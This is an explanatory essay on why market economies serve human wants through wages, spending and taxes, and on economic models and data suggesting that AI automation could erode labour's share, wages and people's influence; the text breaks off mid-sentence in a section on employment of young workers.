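# How labour, consumer spending and taxation make market economies serve human welfare, and how automation weakens them

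## How a market economy comes to serve what people want

In a market economy, people and firms decide what to make, buy and sell, at prices they agree on, without a central plan. Nearly every rich country has one, alongside a large state that taxes, regulates and spends. These economies supply billions of people with food, housing and entertainment, although hardly any of the firms involved exist to serve their customers' welfare.

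One explanation for why a market economy serves what people want is that firms and governments depend on people. A firm needs workers, whom it must pay, and customers, whose spending is its revenue. A government needs taxpayers. Artificial intelligence (AI) software and robots able to do most work would weaken all of these dependencies at about the same time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who work mostly on AI, argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the dependencies could fail together, and that people would then lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anybody having planned it. Economists who study automation disagree about how far it will go.

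### The circular flow, and a cup of coffee

Economists picture a market economy as a circular flow. Households work for firms in exchange for wages, then spend the wages on what firms produce, which gives firms the money to keep paying wages. Some households also own firms, buildings or land, and receive profits, interest and rent. The state taxes wages, purchases and profits, and returns the money to the flow as salaries, pensions and payments to road builders.

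Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show what this arrangement achieves. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup. Supplying it takes farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas. Most of them will never meet the drinker and do the work for the money, so the supply doesn't depend on their goodwill. Say the cup costs four dollars. The café stays open only if enough people would rather have the coffee than the four dollars. Its owner passes most of the takings on to the barista, the landlord and the roaster, the roaster pays an importer, and some of the money eventually reaches a farm. If customers switch to tea, less money reaches the growers, and some of them will plant something else.

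The coffee drinker usually earned her four dollars by doing something that somebody else was willing to pay for. She may well be a dentist whose patients include baristas. If she could no longer earn and had no other income, the businesses from farm to café would have no reason to supply her.

### Why it pays to make people better off

Employers who need workers have a reason to treat them tolerably, because they have to offer something better than the workers' next-best option in pay, hours or conditions. A state that needs a productive workforce has a similar reason to pay for schools and clinics.

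Consumer spending rewards firms for making what people want. A firm earns revenue only when buyers prefer its product to anything else they could buy with the same money, so it can expand if it guesses correctly what people want and shrinks if it doesn't.

Taxation gives a government an incentive to help people prosper, because its revenue grows when they earn and spend more. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil, which political scientists call rentier states, lack much of this incentive.

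### How large the flows are

Statisticians measure a country's output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year for final use. They can add it up by who spends the money or by who earns it.

Household consumption accounted for 67.7% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. Investment, government purchases and net trade accounted for the rest. Kulveit and colleagues describe consumption's share as fairly stable at around 70%, but depression and war can change it substantially. It was 81.8% in 1932 and 62.7% in 1941, according to the Bureau.

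The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for work: wages, benefits, and the part of self-employed people's income that rewards their own labour. The capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings, land and firms. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at about 60% of GDP and call it "remarkably stable" for over a century, one of the regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that accrues to workers. For the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government, it fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest reading since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The two figures cover different things, so the gap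 between them means little, but the record low casts some doubt on the claim of stability, whether or not AI contributed to it.

Taxes vary more from country to country. In 2024 they came to 25.6% of GDP in the United States and 38.0% in Germany, compared with an average of 34.1% across the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, according to provisional figures in the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, put German taxes at 41.4% of GDP for 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tax-to-GDP ratio edges higher but remains below EU average* (2026). Most of the difference between the two German figures comes from how the OECD and Eurostat count taxes, since Eurostat's figure for 2024 was already 40.3%.

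How much a government can collect depends on its tax base, meaning the incomes, purchases or assets it taxes. The OECD sorts taxes by their base, into taxes on income and profits, social security contributions, and taxes on payrolls, property, and goods and services. The European Commission also estimates how much of the European Union's tax revenue comes from labour. In 2024, 51.5% came from labour, 26.8% from consumption and 21.6% from capital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026). Labour and consumption together supplied more than three quarters of the revenue.

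The shares of consumption, labour and tax can't meaningfully be added together, because the same dollar can appear in all three. A barista's wage counts towards the labour share, part of it becomes tax, and the rest becomes consumption when she buys lunch. Comparing the shares is more useful. If Americans receive around 60% of GDP for their work and consume around 68% of it, some of that consumption must be paid for with other money, such as dividends, rents, pensions, benefits and borrowing, even before workers pay tax or save. Wages are the main source of purchasing power (what a person's income and wealth can buy), but they have never been the only one.

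### What "alignment" means here, and whom it leaves out

In AI research, alignment usually refers to whether an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to whole societies. They define an economy's alignment as the degree to which what it produces satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that any existing economy satisfies people completely, and they set aside whether the result is ethical or just. An economy could do well on this measure and still be cruel. Markets have supported many trades that most people now find repugnant, and human trafficking continues because there is demand for it.

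The coffee example makes markets look better than they are, as Kulveit and colleagues concede. A sale can harm people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call an externality. For example, a plantation that fouls a river harms the villagers downstream, and neither the grower nor the coffee drinker pays for the damage. A monopolist can charge more for worse service because its customers have nowhere else to go. Sellers often know things about a product that buyers don't.

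A deeper limit is that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them, so a rich person can outbid a hungry poor person for resources, even to satisfy a whim. People with no money have no influence on what markets produce. Those with no work to sell have influence only through savings, family, charity or the state, and markets left to themselves have never provided for people who have none of these.

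This limit matters to the argument about AI because it shows, on a small scale, what losing wages does to a person's standing in the market. But businesses respond to purchasing power whatever its source. Retired people in rich countries mostly do no paid work, yet shops compete hard for their custom because they have pensions and savings to spend. It is unclear whether pensions, dividends and benefits could do the same for nearly everybody, with few workers left to pay in.

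### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues separate two ways in which people keep large systems aligned. People do it explicitly when they boycott a company, go on strike, buy according to their values, avoid working in certain industries, donate, or vote. They also do it implicitly, without intending to. A café chain that hires baristas, for example, spreads purchasing power without trying to. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

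Shopping can steer the economy deliberately or unintentionally. The paper lists consumer choice among the explicit controls, yet it also describes the economy as driven mostly by preferences that people reveal without meaning to steer anything. These can both be true, because a boycott is deliberate, whereas someone who buys a coffee on the way to work affects what farmers plant only as a side effect.

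The case rests on six claims, which in brief are these:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments. These broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Deliberate human action and dependence on human labour and thought keep them that way.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both forms of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from human wants.
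4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power can buy policy, for example, and policy can bring more economic power.
6. If the drift goes far enough, above all in several systems at once, people could no longer command resources or influence events. At the extreme they might be unable to feed themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

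On this account, ordinary competition is enough to push firms to replace people with AI, without any plot by AI systems or their owners. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that lets software make decisions faster. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Hiring a person also brings minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, few of which have equivalents for AI systems. People who think machines will soon do a job also have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more attractive.

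Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters had the state share out the gains from automation, the problem would shift to the state. People living on state payments would need the state to stay responsive to them just when it no longer needed their taxes. The state would also gain power over them that it lacked when they earned their own living.

That is a real weak point, but it doesn't show that voters would lose. Elections, courts and property rights would not end as soon as wages did. The paper's summary says that these systems have stayed aligned "only because" they needed human participation. The word "only" is too strong for the evidence, which consists of plausible incentives and historical parallels such as oil states. According to the paper, no past society could do without its people, so direct evidence either way is hard to find.

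### Substitutes and complements

The economic half of the argument depends on whether AI replaces human work or makes it more valuable. Two inputs are substitutes if a firm can use one in place of the other, and complements if each is more useful alongside the other. A vending machine is a substitute for a barista, while an espresso machine is a complement because it needs someone to run it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that calculators took over arithmetic but still needed a person who understood what to calculate and why. They expect AI to handle more and more of that judgement too.

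Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. For machinery and labour it is

σ = (percentage change in machinery per worker) ÷ (percentage change in wages relative to the cost of machinery)

Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, and gross complements when it is below 1. The dividing line is 1 because cheaper machinery lowers labour's share of income above that value and raises it below. Suppose machinery becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms use about 17% more machinery per worker. This outweighs the lower price, so spending on machinery rises by about 5% relative to the wage bill, and the labour share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machinery per worker,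 so spending on it falls by about 5% relative to the wage bill, and the labour share rises.

Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls, at least for a while, if total income grows fast enough. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified scenario, wages climb at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

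## What happens to wages and the labour share when machines can do the work

The elasticity of substitution groups all machinery together and all labour together, so it describes only crudely what a new machine does in a workplace. An ordering screen in a café takes orders, but the barista still makes the coffee, wipes the tables and apologises for delays. Much of the recent economics of automation therefore starts from tasks instead of whole jobs.

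### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes production as a long list of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. In this model, a firm uses a machine for a task when the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

Suppose taking the order for a cup of coffee costs a café a dollar in barista time, and a screen can do it for ten cents. With the screen, the café needs fewer hours of work per cup, which is the displacement effect. It also saves 90 cents a cup, so it can cut its price and sell more coffee, and its customers can spend what they save elsewhere. Both increase demand for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. If the screen costs 95 cents per cup, the café will still install it and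 the barista will lose the same hours, but the café saves only five cents a cup, so demand grows much less. A machine that is barely good enough to replace people can therefore be worse for wages than one that is far better, at least while workers have other tasks to move to.

Wages can therefore rise or fall, but in this model automation always lowers labour's share of income, because money that used to pay for somebody's time now pays for a machine. The rule that cheaper machinery raises labour's share when the elasticity is below 1 applies to machines becoming cheaper at tasks they already do. A faster espresso machine can make the barista's remaining work more valuable, whereas the ordering screen takes some of that work away. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses the simplest version of the model, in which labour's share of a sector's income equals the fraction of tasks that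 people still do, so each extra percentage point of automation lowers that share by one percentage point.

Two centuries of automation have not left people with very little to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that new tasks keep appearing in which people have an advantage over machines. These tasks bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect), and in their model they always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they used American industry data to compare this effect with displacement, the loss of tasks to machines. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

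AI may not leave people the usual supply of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, which was reasonable when each machine did one thing and a person could retrain faster than engineers could build the next machine. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new tasks are new combinations of simpler tasks that already exist. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. An AI system that can do each of the simpler tasks can probably do the combination too, perhaps as soon as someone invents it.

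### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

People often treat a falling labour share and falling wages as the same thing. A small worked example separates them. Take an economy in which

output = K^(1/3) × H^(2/3)

Here K is ordinary capital such as buildings and vehicles, which stays at one unit. H is work, done partly by people (L, which also stays at one unit) and partly by AI (A):

H = [0.9 × L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.1 × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

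σ is the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. At the start A is 1, so H is 1 and output is 1. This kind of formula always gives a third of income to the owners of K and two thirds to whoever supplies the work. People account for nine tenths of the work, so they get 60% of income.

If AI labour grows from 1 to 100 and σ is 2, both inner exponents are one half, and H becomes (0.9 + 0.1 × 10)² = 3.61. Output rises to 3.61^(2/3), or about 2.35. People's part of the payment for work falls from 0.9 out of 1.0 to 0.9 out of 1.9, which lowers the labour share to about 32%. Wages still rise by about 24%, from 0.60 to 0.74, because workers receive a smaller share of a much larger output.

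| Elasticity between human and AI labour | Output (was 1.00) | Labour share (was 60%) | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 67% | +19% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 32% | +24% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 20% | none |
| 4 | 3.48 | 15% | −14% |

The labour share falls whenever the elasticity exceeds 1, but wages fall only when it exceeds 3. The formula for the wage shows why:

wage = 0.6 × H^(1/σ − 1/3)

The 1/σ term arises because human work becomes scarcer relative to AI work, which makes human work more valuable. This effect is weaker the more easily one kind of work can replace the other. The −1/3 term arises because all the extra work has to share the same buildings and vehicles, which makes each hour of work less productive. The two terms cancel when σ is 3, which is one divided by capital's exponent.

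Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives the same two thresholds in a fuller model with saving, retirement and children. With an elasticity of 2, 10% more AI capital raises output per worker by 1.38%, but displacement offsets 1.03 points of that, so wages rise by 0.35%. Yango considers falling wages implausible because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates describe capital in general, most of which needed people to operate it, so they may not apply to software that can do a whole job. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

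The fall in wages at an elasticity of 4 also depends on K staying at 1. If investors add buildings and vehicles until the return on them is back to its original level, K grows in step with H and the −1/3 drops out of the formula. Wages then rise by about 60% instead of falling by 14%. The labour share is 15% in both cases, so it is much easier to predict than the wage, which depends on how quickly other investment keeps up with AI.

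### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh built their model to represent machines taking over the last tasks that only people can do, which a fixed elasticity can't represent. They ask what happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task that people can.

They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Adding a column of numbers needs almost none, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing power, and that amount rises exponentially as computing improves. In any task that machines can do, a machine and a person are interchangeable. The tasks are complements, because finished products need all of them.

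While people are scarce compared with machines, they work only on tasks that machines can't do, and they earn more than a machine would. As automation proceeds, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Eventually there are more people than those tasks need, and the rest have to do work that machines can also do, for what a machine earns. Everyone's wage then falls to that level. When this happens depends on how much capital there is per worker. With ten units per worker, it happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

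In one of their examples with that much capital, and with tasks that are strong complements, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Somebody looking at this economy at 75% would have seen only rising pay. Wages start to fall at around 83%, and have lost about 85% of their value when they reach their lowest point at 91%. Only humans can do the remaining 9% of tasks at that point, so wages can collapse well before full automation.

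Investment delays the drop, because more capital makes people scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it, starting each with a labour share of 66%:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never run out of new ones. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast.
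- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the end.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, stay down until capital catches up in about year nine, and then start growing again.

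With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about when AGI might arrive. The model has a single household that owns all the capital, so the household gets richer even as its wage collapses. Most real households own far too little capital to make up for such a fall in wages.

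Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages eventually recover and keep rising, even with every task automated. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages do worse. When a tenth of income goes to minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they don't combine them in one model, so their work doesn't establish where wages would end up after AGI. They also show that if people differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable workers may earn more and more while everybody else's pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

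### Restrepo: pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who also helped develop the task model, looks at where the process ends. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can replicate each kind of work, with robots for the physical part, and that total computing grows without limit. Even then, firms don't necessarily automate everything, because computing power is scarce at any given time and has other uses.

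Restrepo divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work unless the price of that work rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are plausible examples. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and possibly academic economics as examples.

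An economy that relied on people for any bottleneck would stop growing, because the supply of people is limited. Computing therefore eventually takes over every bottleneck, though people may still work on them too. From then on, human labour adds to computing instead of multiplying it. Skilled people make a new data centre more valuable before AGI, but afterwards an extra worker is worth the same as a few extra chips.

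The value of the computing needed to do a person's work limits what that person can earn. Suppose that replicating an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing that could otherwise produce something worth $30. No employer will pay the bookkeeper more than $30 an hour, and if software does the same work alongside her, competition between employers will bring her pay to about $30. Some supplementary work has not been automated because the people who do it earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost.

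Pay then stops growing while output keeps growing with the amount of computing, so labour's share goes to zero. Restrepo's ceiling on the share is the computing equivalent of all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the computing that machines do. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all computers together can now manage about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains would perform about 10^26 to 10^28, so on these figures machine computing must grow at least 100,000-fold before the ceiling falls to a half. The ceiling could fall sooner, because software may need far less computing than a brain to do the same work, and the labour share can fall long before the ceiling forces it to.

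Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are no lower than they would be in an economy with no computing at all. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh, which is a fall from a peak that wages reach partway through automation. In their basic model, with a given stock of capital, wages after full automation are also exactly what they would be with no automation. Today's workers are somewhere on the way up to that peak or past it, so their wages could still fall a long way without breaking Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so some occupations can lose heavily.

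How rough the transition is depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work gradually as computing becomes affordable. People have time to move to other work, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and the limit is algorithms, a breakthrough can automate an occupation all at once. Workers who lose their last remaining task this way see their pay drop suddenly, while people in occupations that AI can't yet do may earn a large premium for a while.

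### Comparative advantage guarantees work, not a living

Economists' standard reply to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. It implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a data centre can produce either 1,000 contracts or 100 maths lessons, and a person can produce either one contract or one lesson. Producing a lesson takes the data centre as long as writing ten contracts, but takes the person only as long as writing one. It therefore makes sense to hire the person to teach and use the data centre to write more contracts.

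The argument is correct, but it assumes that computing is limited and that hiring is nearly free. If a data centre has idle capacity, using it for teaching displaces no other work. If finding, managing and insuring a tutor costs more per lesson than the computing she saves, nobody will hire her at any wage.

Even when these conditions hold, a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a worker enough pay to live on. Each lesson the tutor gives saves a hundredth of an hour of the data centre's time. If that time rents for $2,000 an hour, she can earn up to $20 a lesson, but if it rents for $100, she can earn at most $1. She has a comparative advantage at either price, but she can't live on $1 a lesson. Working horses also kept some comparative advantage over motor vehicles, but people stopped using most horses because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling.

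People need food, housing and energy, and AI also needs land and energy. Restrepo's proof that workers as a group can't lose assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He says the proof fails otherwise, because people in the zone without AI would have to bid against the AI economy for everything else they need. He still thinks the losses would be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would benefit people who own land, but a tenant with only her labour to sell could still end up worse off.

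### If some tasks stay human

The most hopeful argument for labour is that machines may never be able to do certain essential tasks. Because tasks are complements, making some of them cheap and abundant raises the value of those that stay scarce. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers earn far more, since they would otherwise take better-paid jobs.

Putting numbers into Korinek and Suh's production formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that machines can do 90% of tasks but never the remaining 10%, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With nine units of capital per worker, labour gets 10% of income. With 81 units it gets half, and with 810 it gets 91%, because the machines' output is then so plentiful that nearly all the value lies in the tasks that only people can do. Investors would probably stop well before 810 units, since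 each unit would earn only about 1% of what it earned when there were nine.

If machines turn out to be able to learn nine tenths of those remaining tasks, then with 810 units of capital, labour's share drops from 91% to 8% and wages fall by about 30%. So a high labour share at one moment is no evidence that workers are safe, and it gives firms a strong reason to automate the tasks that people still do.

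The pace of automation therefore matters as much as whether it ever finishes. Korinek and Suh find that, with the parameter values they chose, wages keep growing forever if machines take over no more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below 9%, labour also keeps a stable share of income. They state that labour's share tends to one between 9% and 18%, but the growth rates they give imply that it falls towards zero. If machines take over 12% a year, for example, wages grow by 12% and output by 18%. These thresholds depend on an economy that can grow by 18% a year, so they should not be taken as limits for a real economy.

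Whether any tasks stay out of machines' reach is partly an empirical question about how AI improves. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that get better at tasks as data accumulate. Under its assumptions, the data useful for each task grow roughly in step, so no task falls permanently behind and machines end up cheaper than people at almost everything. Labour then can't keep a positive share of income in the long run. The result would not apply to a task for which useful data stayed scarce.

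*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks that still needs a person as long as one of those tasks does. As automation approaches completion, the number of such jobs shrinks, and total labour income can shrink with it. Average income in the remaining jobs can still hold steady or rise, because AI makes the people in them more productive. Statistics on the pay of people in work could therefore look healthy throughout, so anyone monitoring labour income would also need to track the number of jobs.

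### Paying for a person

Some goods and services are valuable partly because a human provides them. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes three sources of this value. A therapist's client may want the attention of somebody who has chosen to be there. A buyer of handmade pottery wants an object that a particular person worked on. Where the law requires a licensed professional to take responsibility, that professional has to sign even if AI did the work.

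Restrepo doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. He suggests that few parents would refuse the best medical treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. In his model, enough computing can make up for any lack of human warmth, so the preference for people only raises the price at which a machine takes over.

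This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. It is less convincing where human involvement is part of what the customer is buying. Computers have been able to beat the world's best chess players since the 1990s, but fans still follow human tournaments. A machine might make a bowl that is impossible to tell apart from a potter's, but a potter still wouldn't have made it. If people spend enough on things like this, Restrepo's first assumption fails, and his ceiling on pay no longer holds.

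Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for people although machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after AGI, but that the jobs might not last. If AI judges are shown to be fairer, it may become hard to defend leaving trials to biased humans, and robots might become good enough to pass for people.

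If machines do everything except these jobs, labour's share of income equals the share of all spending, including investment, that goes to pay for human work. To hold that share up as the economy grows, spending on human services would have to rise in proportion to income. Somebody whose income rises tenfold may well see more live music and hire a personal trainer, but her time is limited, so she would have to pay much higher prices for each concert or session for her spending to keep pace.

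Her spending would also reach only some workers. Chess supports only a few hundred professionals. Care is a much larger field, and could employ a great many people as the number of old people grows. But *Human-Provenance Verification* points out that women, migrants and people on low incomes do a disproportionate share of care work, and that a premium for human care might never reach these workers. A rich client may pay well for a private nurse, while a public nursing home without such clients buys robots.

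## What the data show so far about AI and the labour share

The American labour share is at a record low, but it was falling long before generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and code), and economists still disagree about why. Although automation always lowers the labour share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the record low does not by itself show that AI has already begun to shift income away from workers.

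### What counts as income from work

The measured labour share depends on how much self-employed income is counted as pay for work. Suppose an economy earns $100, of which employees receive $50, companies and landlords keep $38, and self-employed people such as plumbers and café owners make $12. The labour share is 62% if all of the self-employed income counts as pay for work, 50% if none does, and about 57% if it is divided in the same proportion as the other $88. American statisticians instead assume that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the published decline over the previous 25 years to this method.

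Depreciation also affects labour's measured share. If workers receive $55 of a $100 output and $15 goes on replacing worn-out equipment, labour gets 55% of gross output but about 65% of net output, which is what remains after replacement. If pay then falls to $53 and depreciation rises to $18, the gross share drops by two points but the net share stays at about 65%, so the owners are no better off. Computers and software wear out or go out of date much faster than buildings, so heavy investment in AI could lower labour's gross share while barely changing its net share.

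The accounting treatment of software also affects the measured labour share. A firm with $100 of output might have a wage bill of $60, including $10 for programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Statisticians used to count that software as a running cost but now count it as investment, which raises measured output to $110 and cuts the labour share from 60% to about 55% without changing anyone's pay. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) found that this treatment of software, research and similar assets explains the entire long-run decline in the American labour share.

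National accounts treat homeowners as producing housing for themselves and count almost all of the resulting income as capital income. The labour share of GDP therefore depends partly on the housing market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) avoids this by using the nonfarm business sector, which covers about 76% of GDP and excludes owner-occupied housing.

Pay in company shares is harder to count. American statistics count most gains on employees' stock options as wages, but only when the employee exercises the options, which may be years after the work. A founder's gains on shares she has held from the start never count as wages, even if they are mostly a reward for working long hours.

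### The American series and the international one

Labour's share of nonfarm business output fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the 2026 figure to 53.7%. It first published 52.8% for the second quarter, but must have revised that upwards too, because the third quarter's 53.0% is now the record low. The share in the third quarter of 2025 was 53.8%, a record low at the time (Fortune, 2026). It therefore fell by about 0.8 points over the year, only about twice the 0.4-point revision to the first-quarter figure.

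Hourly compensation grew by 1.0% after inflation that year, while output per hour grew by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour, so it falls when pay grows more slowly than that value. If firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the 1.1-point gap between pay and productivity growth would have lowered the share by about 0.6 percentage points.

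How far the labour share has fallen over the long run depends heavily on the series used. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites Bureau figures showing that the American share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Its own estimates use labour's share of total GDP, which fell by only about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, or roughly 6% overall.

The labour share rose slightly on average across Japan, Britain and nine European Union countries between 1995 and 2021. Firms in those countries could buy much the same computers and industrial robots as American firms, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American decline. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the worldwide labour share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, with almost 40% of the fall during the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. Most of the fall came before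 firms were using generative AI.

### Why the share fell before generative AI

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide decline since the early 1980s to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. Their explanation requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be above 1. They estimated it at about 1.25, but most other estimates are well below 1.

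Automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo define it, lowers labour's share of income whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In 2022 they estimated that automation accounted for between 50% and 70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades. But that estimate is about how some groups of workers gained or lost relative to others, not how much of the fall in labour's share was due to automation.

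Other economists put more weight on which firms grew. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, found that sales had shifted towards large, profitable firms whose wage bills are small compared with their revenue. Labour's share at a typical firm changed much less. Barkai (2020) found that American companies' capital costs had also fallen as a share of income, while pure profit had grown. That suggests weaker competition, since replacing workers with machines should have raised spending on capital.

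Trade may also have lowered the labour share. Elsby and colleagues found that payroll shares fell most in the industries most exposed to imports, and that this exposure could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the American payroll share fell over 25 years. Autor and Kausik list weaker unions and changes in the age of the population among the other leading explanations.

These estimates add up to far more than the whole decline, partly because they cover different countries, periods and definitions of the labour share, and partly because the causes overlap. For example, a giant retailer that sells imported goods from automated warehouses fits at least three of the explanations.

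I therefore do not accept the claim in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that a falling labour share is the "surefire marker" of firms adopting AI agents.

 The same fall could come from market power, imports or a change in accounting.

The cause of a falling labour share also matters for wages. Autor and Kausik attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, assuming that innovation or investment in competitive markets caused the decline. If firms instead use market power to take a larger share, wages fall.

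Their estimate has a further weakness. In the simplest version of their formula,

hourly wage = λ × A × k^(1−λ)

where λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour of work and A is the general level of technology. With a λ of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour, a 1% fall in λ raises the wage by about 2.3%. If k is in thousands of dollars instead, it becomes 0.25, and the same fall in λ lowers the wage by about 1.8%. The sign depends on the unit because the formula holds A constant while λ changes, and what that means depends on how one measures capital. The 16% therefore deserves little weight.

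### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most research on AI's effects looks at jobs, for which data arrive faster and in more detail. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far large language models could do or speed up their tasks.

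They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

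The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures fell at least as much in those jobs as in the least exposed ones, so layoffs don't explain the gap. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which are large in many exposed occupations.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people hand Claude whole tasks or work on tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks. They found no such association for working on tasks with Claude.

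Three of their own checks weaken the case:

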